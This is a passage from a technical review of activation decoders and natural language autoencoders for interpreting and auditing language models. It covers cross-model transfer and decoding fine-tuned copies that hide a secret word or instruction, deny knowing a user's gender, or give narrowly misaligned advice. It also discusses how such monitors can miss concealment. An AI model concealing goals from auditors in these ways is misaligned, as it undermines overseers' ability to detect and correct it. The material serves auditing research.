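Chalnev is more sceptical about the result than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are about theirs. The descriptions are specific enough to find the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but he says this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. When the source text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles. He also compared his decoder with linear probes on six classification tasks. GPT-5 answered a yes-or-no question from the decoder's description, while the probe used the activation directly:

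| Task (activation at the last token) | Linear probe | Decoder's description |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The last result was close to guessing. Chalnev suspected this was because the decoder had trained only on English, and a version trained on multilingual data reached 78.5%. This is a case of distribution shift, since the activations already contained information about the language.

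The decoder also often failed to report the results of arithmetic. For expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", it gave the right answer in 46% of cases with one-digit answers and never with longer ones, and it mostly named common numbers such as 5 or 10. A probe on the same activations recovered the first digit of two-digit answers every time. Chalnev's post is an interim report on one fairly small model, with only 50 expressions at each level of difficulty, so his figures are weak evidence of how an NLA for Opus 4.6 would do on the same tasks.

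### Reconstruction does not require truth

The loss doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. If two explanations lead the reconstructor to the same vector, they get the same reconstruction reward, even if one is false. For a text about a Korean dynasty, an explanation that mentions one of its kings may move the reconstruction in the right direction even when the text never mentions him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective doesn't require the explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

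In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (2026), Zhang and Turner tested how much of an NLA's plausibility comes from the warm start. For Qwen2.5-7B, they replaced Claude's warm-start descriptions with entirely implausible ones. After reinforcement learning, the resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as one with a normal start, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. NLAs were more robust to milder changes, such as irrelevant statements in the descriptions. A high FVE therefore doesn't show that an NLA's explanations are sensible, and much of the sense in a normal NLA's explanations comes from the descriptions Claude wrote.

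Dingeto measured how much the score depends on individual claims in a released NLA's explanations for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, although the explanations as a whole reconstructed well, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2% is a lower bound, because the check often misses claims that do matter. Paraphrasing hardly affected the score and hiding the content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject of the explanation.

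A verbalizer can also earn a good reward by copying the source text without explaining anything. It can't copy a whole context, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train on activations from contexts longer than the 500 tokens it may write, but a short excerpt may be enough. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 for Qwen3-8B. That is within the range of the Claude NLAs, though for a different model. Bazzani and Mossing's ordinary NLA quoted only 2.8 consecutive tokens on average.

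Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is one of identification. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs text that distinguishes it from others, and a sentence can do this while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. A library's shelf mark leads a reader to one book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes the related conjecture that training for reconstruction does not select against explanations with false claims. Šekrst and Geld contrast this with experiments in which researchers first state what an internal feature represents, then change it and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted. The test in those experiments is separate from the explanation, whereas in an NLA the model that tests the explanation was trained together with the model that writes it.

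Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the explanations became more informative over training, regardless of what the objective requires, and that they corroborated their main findings with other methods. They also argue that an NLA may be more honest than the explained model, because the verbalizer is rewarded for conveying as much of the activation as possible, including what the explained model would conceal. That reward encourages the verbalizer to convey information, but not necessarily through the literal meaning of its words, which is what people read.

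### Changing the inputs and the reward

Bazzani and Mossing looked for better training methods. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, normally to explain layer 24, and designed tests that resemble the work of auditing a model. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it answered better from the explanations than from the text itself. This suggests that its activations contain clues it can't report, although the verbalizer may have drawn some of the conclusions itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the test doesn't carry over to strong models.

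They tried four changes, with three training runs for each:

| Change | What it does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers | The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers; the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24 | Better at finding secret words and injected concepts that appear in early layers |
| Earlier tokens | A learned attention step condenses the activations of all earlier tokens into one extra vector | Better at dating books, similar elsewhere |
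| Averaged activations | A quarter of the training examples are averages over 4 to 256 tokens | Better at secret words and injected concepts when averaging over many tokens |
| Reward for true claims | A language model checks the explanations against the source text for the last 50 rounds of training | More accurate claims, less sensitivity to injected concepts |

All scores improved sharply over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the NLAs got worse at dating books and at naming a plausible method behind Qwen's answers to mathematics problems, even as the reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that naming the method may help an auditor but contribute little to rebuilding the vector, so other content gradually displaces it in the explanations.

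Scores on two tests, one on bloggers' ages and one on misleading hints, did not improve with longer training or with the new methods. The task in the hint test is to tell whether Qwen got a multiple-choice question wrong because of a mark beside a wrong option. The right answer depends on what Qwen would have done without the mark, and Bazzani and Mossing think activations may hold little information of this kind.

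Lek and colleagues changed the reward itself, because they found a second gap in it. A reconstructor that has to commit to one vector can do no better, on average, than a squared error of

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation z. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the error stays at 2. The verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

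In the Flow-NLA version, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and uses the explanation to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good guesses, but the explanation "horizontal" identifies (1, 0) as the right one. The reward adds up how much the explanation improves the guesses over many levels of noise.

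For Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA scored about the same as the standard method on classification (83.8% against 84.2%). Its explanations had fewer writing defects (0.89 each against 1.38) and a smaller share of claims without support in the source text (60.8% against 77.8%). The pattern was similar for the other two models. Lek and colleagues relied on automated judges and caution that other differences between the setups may account for some of the improvement. Flow-NLA still rewards any text that helps predict the activation, which can include unsupported claims.

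Only Bazzani and Mossing's reward for true claims addresses truth directly. When they applied it throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague statement is rarely wrong. Applying it only for the last fifty rounds avoided most of this. The reward also brings back a kind of label, since a judge model has to compare each explanation with the source text. The judge can check whether a text mentions a Korean language course, but it can't check claims about the explained model's own state, which auditors most want to rely on, so those claims are neither rewarded nor penalized.

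## Can one model explain the activations of a different model?

Nearly all the trained decoders described so far began as copies of the model they explain. A stronger model used as the decoder, or one decoder shared by many models, would have to read vectors that none of its own layers would produce, so the distribution shift is larger than when a vector moves between layers of one model.

### Why the vectors don't match

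Often the vectors don't even have the same size. An activation has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B.

Equal size doesn't make two models compatible. Qwen3-8B also uses 4,096 entries, but nothing in training gives its seventeenth entry the meaning that the seventeenth entry has in Llama. Models start from random weights, and many arrangements of the same information work equally well. To see why, suppose someone rotates all of a model's activations with a rotation matrix R, then changes every weight matrix W that reads them to WRᵀ. The matrix Rᵀ undoes the rotation, so

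(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

Ignoring some rescaling between layers, the altered model produces the same text as before, although all of its activations have changed. Two models trained separately may therefore represent the same concepts along entirely different directions.

Models also differ in the typical length of their activation vectors and in their number of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.1 70B has 80, so layer 20 is late in the 8B model but early in the 70B model.

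### Fitting a mapping between models

The usual remedy is to fit the same kind of mapping as in the tuned lens, f(h) = Ah + b, between two models instead of two layers of one model. The matrix A has one row for each entry of the decoder model's vectors and one column for each entry of the explained model's vectors. For example, suppose the explained model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and the decoder model represents them as (0, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 0). With b = 0, the matrix with rows (0, 4), (3, 0) and (0, 0) converts both correctly, changing the number of entries, the direction and the length of each vector.

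To learn the mapping, researchers run the same text through both models, record the two activations for each token, and fit A and b by the same regression as for the tuned lens, with the decoder model's activation as the value to predict. This needs no labels. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used 10,000 passages, as they did for the tuned lens. The activations are paired by token, so the models should split text in the same way. This is one reason why Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, used two models from the Pythia family, which share a tokenizer.

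This objective has two weaknesses for auditing a model. Squared error depends mostly on the common, large differences between activations, so a mapping can lose a rare concept while barely increasing the error, and auditors are often looking for rare concepts. The regression also treats every difference between the two models as an error to reduce. If the explained model represents a text unusually, a mapping that fits well may partly replace that representation with the decoder model's own.

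A mapping can also come from labelled explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a matrix Π for each layer of the explained model together with the decoder's weights, to lower the loss

L = −log p(E | Πv)

where v is the vector to be explained and E is its correct description. Between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, each of these matrices contains 8,192 × 4,096 numbers, about 33.6 million, which is a lot to learn from labels alone. The converters in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* play a similar role.

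### Vicuna 7B explained by Vicuna 13B

The best-known positive result comes from the Patchscopes paper. Ghandeharioun and colleagues converted Vicuna 7B's activations with fitted mappings and injected them into Vicuna 13B. The two models are different sizes of the same LLaMA family, further trained on conversations that users had shared.

One test used the copying prompt ("cat->cat; 135->135; …") to see whether the larger model could predict the next token from the converted activation. With the best of many layer combinations, the prediction matched in 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for a similar pair, Pythia 6.9B and 12B. Scores were highest when the activation was injected into early layers of the larger model. Layers of the smaller model also tended to work best with the corresponding layers of the larger one, though this pattern was weaker.

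The other test repeated the descriptions of popular and rare names, using activations from the first ten layers. For both kinds of names, Vicuna 13B's descriptions of the 7B model's activations generally overlapped more with Wikipedia than the 7B model's own descriptions did. Some of that gain could come from the larger model's knowledge. If the activation contains just enough information to identify a person, a model that knows more about the person will write a description closer to Wikipedia's.

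With the Pythia pair, by contrast, moving activations from the 6.9B model into the 12B model didn't help, because the smaller model described names better than the larger one did. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be more specialised in producing output than in working out what its input refers to. Their conclusion applies only to models of the same family.

### A good fit that failed

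In June 2026, Zhang and Xin tested a stricter requirement, that a model can use another model's converted activations in the middle of its own computation. They did not ask for written explanations. Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M both read a passage and a question that takes several steps to answer. The researchers used a learned matrix to convert the smaller model's activations at layer 8 and injected the result into layer 16 of the larger model, which then answered the question. They fixed the choice of layers, each about two-thirds of the way through its model, before the final run.

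The matrix fitted well. After scaling all the vectors to the same length, the converted and real activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.974, and the matrix explained 88% of the variance. But injection never reliably helped on the 396 test questions, and usually it destroyed the answer:

| What happened at layer 16 | Answers containing the correct word or phrase |
|---|---|
| No injection | 8.8% |
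| Converted activations added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Converted activations partly replacing the model's own (strength 0.30) | 4.9% |
| Converted activations replacing the model's own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Converted activations from a different question | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |
| The model's own activations put back | 8.8% |

The last row shows that the software itself did no damage. Adding the converted activations raised the score by 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +1.3), which was not reliably better than doing nothing. The score stayed close to the baseline because the strength was only 0.01, which left the larger model's activations almost unchanged.

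One obvious possible cause of the poor results was the length of the injected vectors. Zhang and Xin had trained the matrix on activations scaled to length 1, so its outputs had an average length of 0.85, while the larger model's own activations at that layer averaged 68.70. The vectors that replaced them were therefore about 80 times too short. Rescaling the vectors to the normal length raised the number of correct answers only from about one in 396 questions to about three, compared with 35 without any injection.

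So most of the damage came from the direction of the vectors. A cosine of 0.974 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees. In a vector of length 68.70, that angle produces an error of length about 16, which the layers above have to process as if it were part of the signal. Activations at one layer also tend to share a large common part, so the cosine can be high even when the smaller part specific to the text is wrong. The row with activations from a different question supports this reading. Zhang and Xin take that row as a sign that the identity of the question matters, but 0.5% and 0.8% are so close that the larger model seems to have used almost nothing specific to the question.

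Correcting only the length of one model's activations therefore isn't enough for another model to interpret them. Activation oracles also correct only the length, but they are built from the same model that produced the activations and are trained to interpret them. Zhang and Xin used a different model and kept it frozen.

The experiment is much less informative about whether activations can carry useful information between models. Pythia 160M may not have had any useful information to pass on, since a written note from it didn't help the larger model either (8.3%). Both models are tiny, and a baseline below 9% leaves little room for measurable differences. Replacing the activations across a prompt is also a far larger disturbance than injecting one vector at a placeholder, the method behind Ghandeharioun and colleagues' positive result. Zhang and Xin conclude that future mappings should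 be trained on how well the receiving model can use the vectors, as in Li and colleagues' joint training.

### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider?

Even if a different model can be trained to read another model's activations, a copy of the explained model might still do it better. Researchers call this advantage privileged access, as distinct from privileged information, which is content that the activations hold and the input text doesn't reveal. Li and colleagues tested for privileged access on three tasks. In each, they fine-tuned several decoders on the same examples about one frozen model and compared their scores on new examples.

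The most detailed test used dictionary directions from sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The decoders received a direction in place of a token embedding and learned to write its existing label. Li and colleagues then tested the decoders on 1,550 new directions, and GPT-4.1-mini judged how similar each description was to the label.

They also tested the decoders on complete activations from web text and on differences between the activations for paired sentences, neither of which were in the training data. These vectors have no labels, so another model used the decoder's description of each vector to predict how strongly it would match the tokens of various texts. The scores below are the correlations between the predicted and real matches, multiplied by 100.

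| Decoder for Llama 3.1 8B | New dictionary directions | Complete activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mapping fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mapping starting from random numbers | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
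| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five injection strengths | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On familiar kinds of vector, the 70B model came within about two points of a copy of the explained model. On complete activations it scored 16 points lower than the copy, and both it and Qwen scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B did without any training. The 70B model and Qwen had learned to label dictionary directions, but much less of that ability carried over to ordinary activations, which are what people usually want explained. A decoder from another model seems more vulnerable to distribution shift than a copy is.

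Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, explained Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself. The two have the same architecture and similar training, so their activations are probably very similar. Li and colleagues propose that a decoder's performance depends on this similarity. A result with the 70B model supports this. Fitting its mapping to matched activations beforehand raised its score on complete activations from 12.6 to 33.8. They also repeated part of the test using activations from Gemma 2 9B. A copy of Gemma 2 9B scored 43% on new dictionary directions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34%, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57%.

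These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has special insight into itself. A model's advantage in explaining its own activations seems to come from a shared format, which closely related models also have. Calling this advantage "privileged" is misleading, but it is very useful in practice.

With about 0.8% of the training features (1,024 per layer), Llama 3.1 8B reached 89% of its final score on complete activations, while Qwen reached 46%. Part of Qwen's disadvantage may come from starting its mapping at random values. Li and colleagues didn't try fitting the mapping beforehand, which had greatly helped the 70B model.

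The existing labels are also noisy. When a person examined 100 of the trained decoder's descriptions that the judge had scored 0, only about 27 were clear mistakes by the decoder, and poor labels were the most common cause of the low scores. The noise affects all the decoders, so it matters more for their absolute scores than for their ranking.

### Two more tasks

The other two tasks used Qwen3-8B as the explained model and compared a copy of it with Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer. The two models are similar in size, so only the results on dictionary directions support the finding that a model can explain its own activations better than a much stronger model can.

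In the activation patching task, the decoder receives a replacement activation vector and predicts whether inserting it changes Qwen's answer, and if so, to what. For example, while Qwen reads "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace the activation for one token, across a quarter of the layers, with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of". In the input ablation task, the decoder reads a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B" and predicts whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, with no injected activation.

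| Decoder for Qwen3-8B | Activation patching, fully correct | Input ablation, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen explains its own computations better than Llama does, and Llama explains its own features better than Qwen does, so neither model is likely to be the better explainer in general.

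### Predicting behaviour instead of reading activations

Two studies from August 2026 found no consistent advantage of this kind, but their models read text, not activations, and predicted how a change to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built their questions from unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a small piece of code could return. After the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. One question was whether renaming the parameters would change the answer. A claimed effect counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15.

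Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. Every training set had 23,944 examples, and both models received identical data about each target. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per target, each model did as well on claims about the other as the other did on claims about itself. All four trained versions came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and only read the conversation.

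In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions about their own behaviour. Such questions can be hard even for strong models. In one case, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether its code would use loops if the prompt also told it to create variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_". Opus said this would make no difference, but it used loops in two of five attempts with the original prompt and in all five with the altered one.

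Zeng and colleagues had models estimate how likely an edit was to change their own or another model's answer. The trained Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. The researchers conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting its own behaviour.

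### Where the findings conflict

These null results are compatible with what Li and colleagues found for dictionary directions and activation patching. A decoder has an advantage when it receives a vector in its own model's format, but not when the input is a plain English prompt, which every model can process. To predict its own behaviour better than another model can, a model would have to use something in its own computation that the training examples don't already teach both models.

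The findings do conflict on the input ablation task, where Qwen led Llama by 25 points even though the task also asks for a prediction from text alone. Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations. Such advantages may be fragile, since an earlier study by Binder and colleagues found none in a similar test with hints and a different pair of models. Or a model may first have to learn the target's general tendencies, which takes little data when every question concerns a hint and far more when the questions come from varied conversations. An advantage might then appear only with a larger dataset.

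The hint task may also favour Qwen as its own decoder for a simpler reason. To know whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, a decoder needs to know what Qwen would have answered without it. A copy of Qwen can work through the question and will tend to make the same mistakes, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. If so, Qwen benefits from having the same knowledge and habits as the explained model, and doesn't need to observe its own processing. Working through the question again would help less with the odd behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues collected, because the decoder has to identify which detail of the prompt caused the behaviour. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

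The safest starting point for a decoder that verbalises activations is a copy of the explained model or a close relative. A stronger model from another family needs a well-fitted mapping before its extra ability helps. Models' advantage in explaining themselves appeared only after training on thousands of examples. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in just 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that removing it changed the answer in about half of them.

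## Does a decoder still work after the explained model has been fine-tuned?

An auditor will usually have a decoder for one version of a model but need to examine another. Developers keep fine-tuning a model up to its release, and outsiders fine-tune open models afterwards. Fine-tuning may have given any of these copies a concealed goal or a false belief. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that training a new NLA for each copy would cost more than the audit itself, so the old decoder has to work on the new copy.

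A fine-tuned copy is much more similar to the original model than a separately trained model is. Its activations have the same number of entries and mostly the same directions. But the auditor wants to know what fine-tuning changed, and the decoder was not trained on those changes. The decoder may be unable to decode the activations at all if the change is large, while after a small change it may describe them as though nothing had changed, and the explanation will look normal.

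To tell whether a decoder has succeeded, researchers need fine-tuned copies of the model whose hidden traits they already know. They usually create such copies on purpose, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also relied on a known fault when they audited a deliberately misaligned Haiku 3.5.

### Oracles and models with secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles, unchanged, on fine-tuned copies that keep one of three kinds of secret:

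- Twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B play the word game Taboo. Each gives hints about one word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never says it.
- Other copies of Gemma 2 9B answer as though the user had a particular gender, and deny knowing it when asked.
- A copy of Llama 3.3 70B receives an instruction in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It follows the instruction without revealing it.

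The researchers prompted a copy with a demand for the secret and recorded its activations as it read the prompt. The copy did not reveal the secret. The researchers then injected the activations into the oracle and asked it one direct question.

The oracle identified the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. This is a large improvement but still a low success rate. On the hidden instruction, its lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, so an oracle built from a 70-billion-parameter model may decode some of it without using anything fine-tuning added.

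The oracle also beat the earlier internals-based methods at inferring the user's gender. On one of the three tasks, however, a method that needs no activations did better than the oracle. The researchers began the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model complete it.

The remaining test models, other than those for PersonaQA (a test with facts about invented people), were narrowly misaligned. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports. They ran each copy and its original on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. A separate language model read the oracle's answers and guessed what the fine-tuning had done, and its guess was graded from 1 to 5.

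The average grade was about 2, the same as for the Activation Difference Lens, an existing method for comparing two models. That method combines Patchscopes with steering, where the difference vector is added to the model's activations to exaggerate the change. A grade of 2 means that the auditing model identified the subject, such as risky finance. Higher grades require noticing that something is wrong with the model. Five of the six copies showed no misaligned behaviour outside their subject, so a higher grade may have been impossible for them.

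### Measuring how far the activations move

Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined the same problem for NLAs in October 2026. They used the released NLAs for four open models, unchanged, on fine-tuned copies of those models. To measure how much fine-tuning had altered an activation, they defined the activation shift. With every activation scaled to length 1, it is

shift = ‖u′ − u‖² / σ²

where u is the original model's activation, u′ is the copy's activation for the same token of the same prompt, and σ² is the average squared distance of the original model's activations from their mean on neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning left the activation's direction unchanged. A shift of 1 means that it moved the activation about as far as an ordinary activation lies from the mean.

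For example, if σ² is 0.4 and fine-tuning turns (1, 0) into (0.96, 0.28), the squared distance is 0.0016 + 0.0784 = 0.08, so the shift is 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2.

Dividing by σ² puts the shift on the same scale as an NLA's fraction of variance explained (FVE). Blasi Núñez and colleagues computed both for 20 Taboo copies of each model, using ten neutral sentences and ten prompts that demand the secret word. Each change in FVE below is the copy's score minus the original model's.

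| Explained model | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

The shift is roughly three to five times larger on prompts about the secret word than on neutral prompts, so an auditor who doesn't know the subject of the fine-tuning could underestimate the shift. Measurements on neutral prompts would have suggested that the Llama copies were a mild case, although the NLA loses much more of its accuracy on prompts that involve the secret.

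The same amount of shift affects some NLAs more than others. Across individual activations, Llama's NLA lost 0.28 of FVE per unit of shift, Gemma's lost about 0.1, and Qwen's lost none. A shift of 0.5 was nearly harmless for Gemma 3 27B, but that may not hold for another model's NLA. Even Llama's worst copies had an FVE comparable to the original Qwen model's, because Llama's NLA started with a higher score.

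These copies are lightly fine-tuned, each with a small LoRA adapter that teaches one behaviour. FVE also showed no significant change on three more Qwen2.5-7B copies that other researchers had trained to give harmful advice, or on one trained on a small set of preferences for a more human tone. By contrast, Qwen2.5-Coder's developers trained it on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. The NLA's reconstructions got so much worse on this model that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the NLA unusable there. Qwen2.5-Coder also descends from the base model, not from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 that the NLA was trained to explain, so the code training may not account for all of the difference.

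Most fine-tuning by companies falls between an adapter that teaches one word game and training on trillions of tokens. The study has no example from that range, so the evidence doesn't show at what point the NLA stops working.

FVE also doesn't show whether an explanation covers what fine-tuning changed. If an NLA described each activation exactly as it would have described the original model's, it would lose about as much FVE as the shift, assuming its existing errors were unrelated to the change. On neutral prompts, that loss would be only about 0.1 for three of the four models. An auditor could easily miss it, or an unrelated gain could hide it. On the secret-word prompts, Gemma 3 27B lost much less FVE than its shift of 0.516, so its explanations probably do include much of the change.

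The gains in the table are also hard to interpret. The calculation keeps σ² fixed at the original model's value, so if a copy's activations vary less than the original's, the score can rise without the explanations getting better. Each score also comes from only 40 activations per copy and type of prompt.

### Does the explanation mention the secret?

Torrielli and colleagues tested this directly in September 2026. They used twelve Taboo copies, three of each of the same four models, with each copy concealing "moon", "ship" or "snow". They used the original NLAs to generate an explanation for every token of each conversation, then counted how many explanations contained the secret word.

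| Explained model | Positions where the explanation names the secret word |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% |

The word appeared in only 3 of the 384 conversations, so the NLAs could rarely have copied it from the text. A stronger check uses the part of each conversation before the reply, where the text is identical for all three copies of a model. There, the explanations named the copy's own word at 12 to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%, a difference that must have come from the activations.

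Llama has the lowest rate here and the largest activation shift in the other study. But Qwen has the second-lowest rate even though its copies lost no FVE, so reconstruction only loosely predicts how often an explanation reveals a secret. The two studies share five authors and use the same NLAs, so they don't independently confirm each other.

An explanation can also name the secret word without revealing that the model is hiding it. At one position in a prompt that asks for the word, the NLA for Gemma 3 12B described the "moon" copy's activation as educational quiz material about the moon. It described the "ship" copy's activation as a word puzzle about "ship", and the "snow" copy's as a word game with winter vocabulary. A researcher who knows about the three secrets would recognise them in these descriptions, but someone who doesn't know that the model has a secret might conclude that it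 was processing a quiz.

### Reading the difference between two models

An auditor who has both versions can subtract the original model's activation from the copy's at the same token and have a decoder explain what remains:

Δ = h′ − h

Subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's removes most of what the two have in common, such as the topic of the prompt, and leaves what fine-tuning added. But this difference, Δ, is an unusual input for a decoder trained on complete activations, because it lacks the component that all complete activations share.

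Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether NLAs can read sums and differences of activations from a single model. In the classic word analogy, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should resemble "queen". They built 30,176 such vectors from a standard set of analogies. At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of explanations contained the fourth word, and almost none contained the subtracted word. The NLA could have found the fourth word by simple association, since a description of Baghdad may mention Iraq anyway. When they kept only the analogies in which the third word alone never led the NLA to the fourth, it still named the fourth word in 77 to 82% of cases.

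Those results suggest that the NLA uses the plus and minus signs in the sum, but the analogies are an easier test than comparing two models. An analogy adds two activations and subtracts one, which leaves one copy of the component they share, whereas subtracting one model's activation from another's removes nearly all of the shared component.

Because the NLA rescales every vector to a fixed length, its explanation can't show how much fine-tuning changed the activation. Even where almost nothing changed, the NLA writes a full description of the small difference.

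Even so, for most of the Taboo copies, explanations of the differences named the secret word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 neutral prompts that don't mention a secret and generated four explanations for each vector. The word appeared most reliably before the user's message, in the system prompt and in the tokens that mark the structure of a chat. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so these vectors are the same for all 20 prompts, and an NLA tends to name the word for all of them or for none. Inside the user's message, the rates were lower, mostly below 30%, but more similar across copies. Gemma 3 12B did worst overall.

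False positives varied a lot between words. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B mentioned "book" in 40% of cases when the copy was hiding a different word, and "song" was also common. To see how much this weakens the evidence, suppose that a copy hides one of 20 equally likely words and that the NLA always names the right one. If it also mentions "book" for 40% of the other copies, the probability that "book" is the secret after one mention is

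1 / (1 + 19 × 0.4) ≈ 12%

If false mentions occurred in only 2% of cases, the probability would be about 72%. An auditor can estimate these rates by running the same NLA on other fine-tuned copies, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend doing before interpreting any difference.

They also repeated the audit of narrowly misaligned models, using three copies of Qwen2.5-7B and an oracle trained for the purpose. For comparison, one auditing model received no information from activations but could send the two models up to five prompts. The grades are averages over five attempts:

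| What the copy learned to give | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods that read activations beat prompting. The NLA did worst of the three, partly because its explanations usually open with a description of genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mention the subject only in passing. The auditing model took the recurring genre label for the main finding. With only three copies, the order of the methods could easily change.

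The oracle's average here is 3.18, compared with about 2 in Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test. One likely reason is that they mixed an equal amount of ordinary chat data into the harmful advice used to train their copies, which removed most of the broader misalignment that higher grades require. The explained models and the oracles also differed between the two tests.

### Retraining the decoder on the copy

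If the activations of a fine-tuned copy of the model differ from those the decoder was trained on, the obvious remedy is to train the decoder on some of the copy's activations. The results depend on what that training rewards.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training two NLAs on difference vectors, with an extra reward for explanations that contained the right word. They trained on six Taboo copies and tested on seven others with different words. The share of explanations that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. False mentions mostly stayed below 2%, but Qwen's NLA began to mention "snow" in up to 12.6% of explanations for several copies with other secret words. When they halved the extra reward, Qwen's explanations came to mention hints and secrets at nearly every position, whatever the vector contained, so they would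 suggest concealment in any model.

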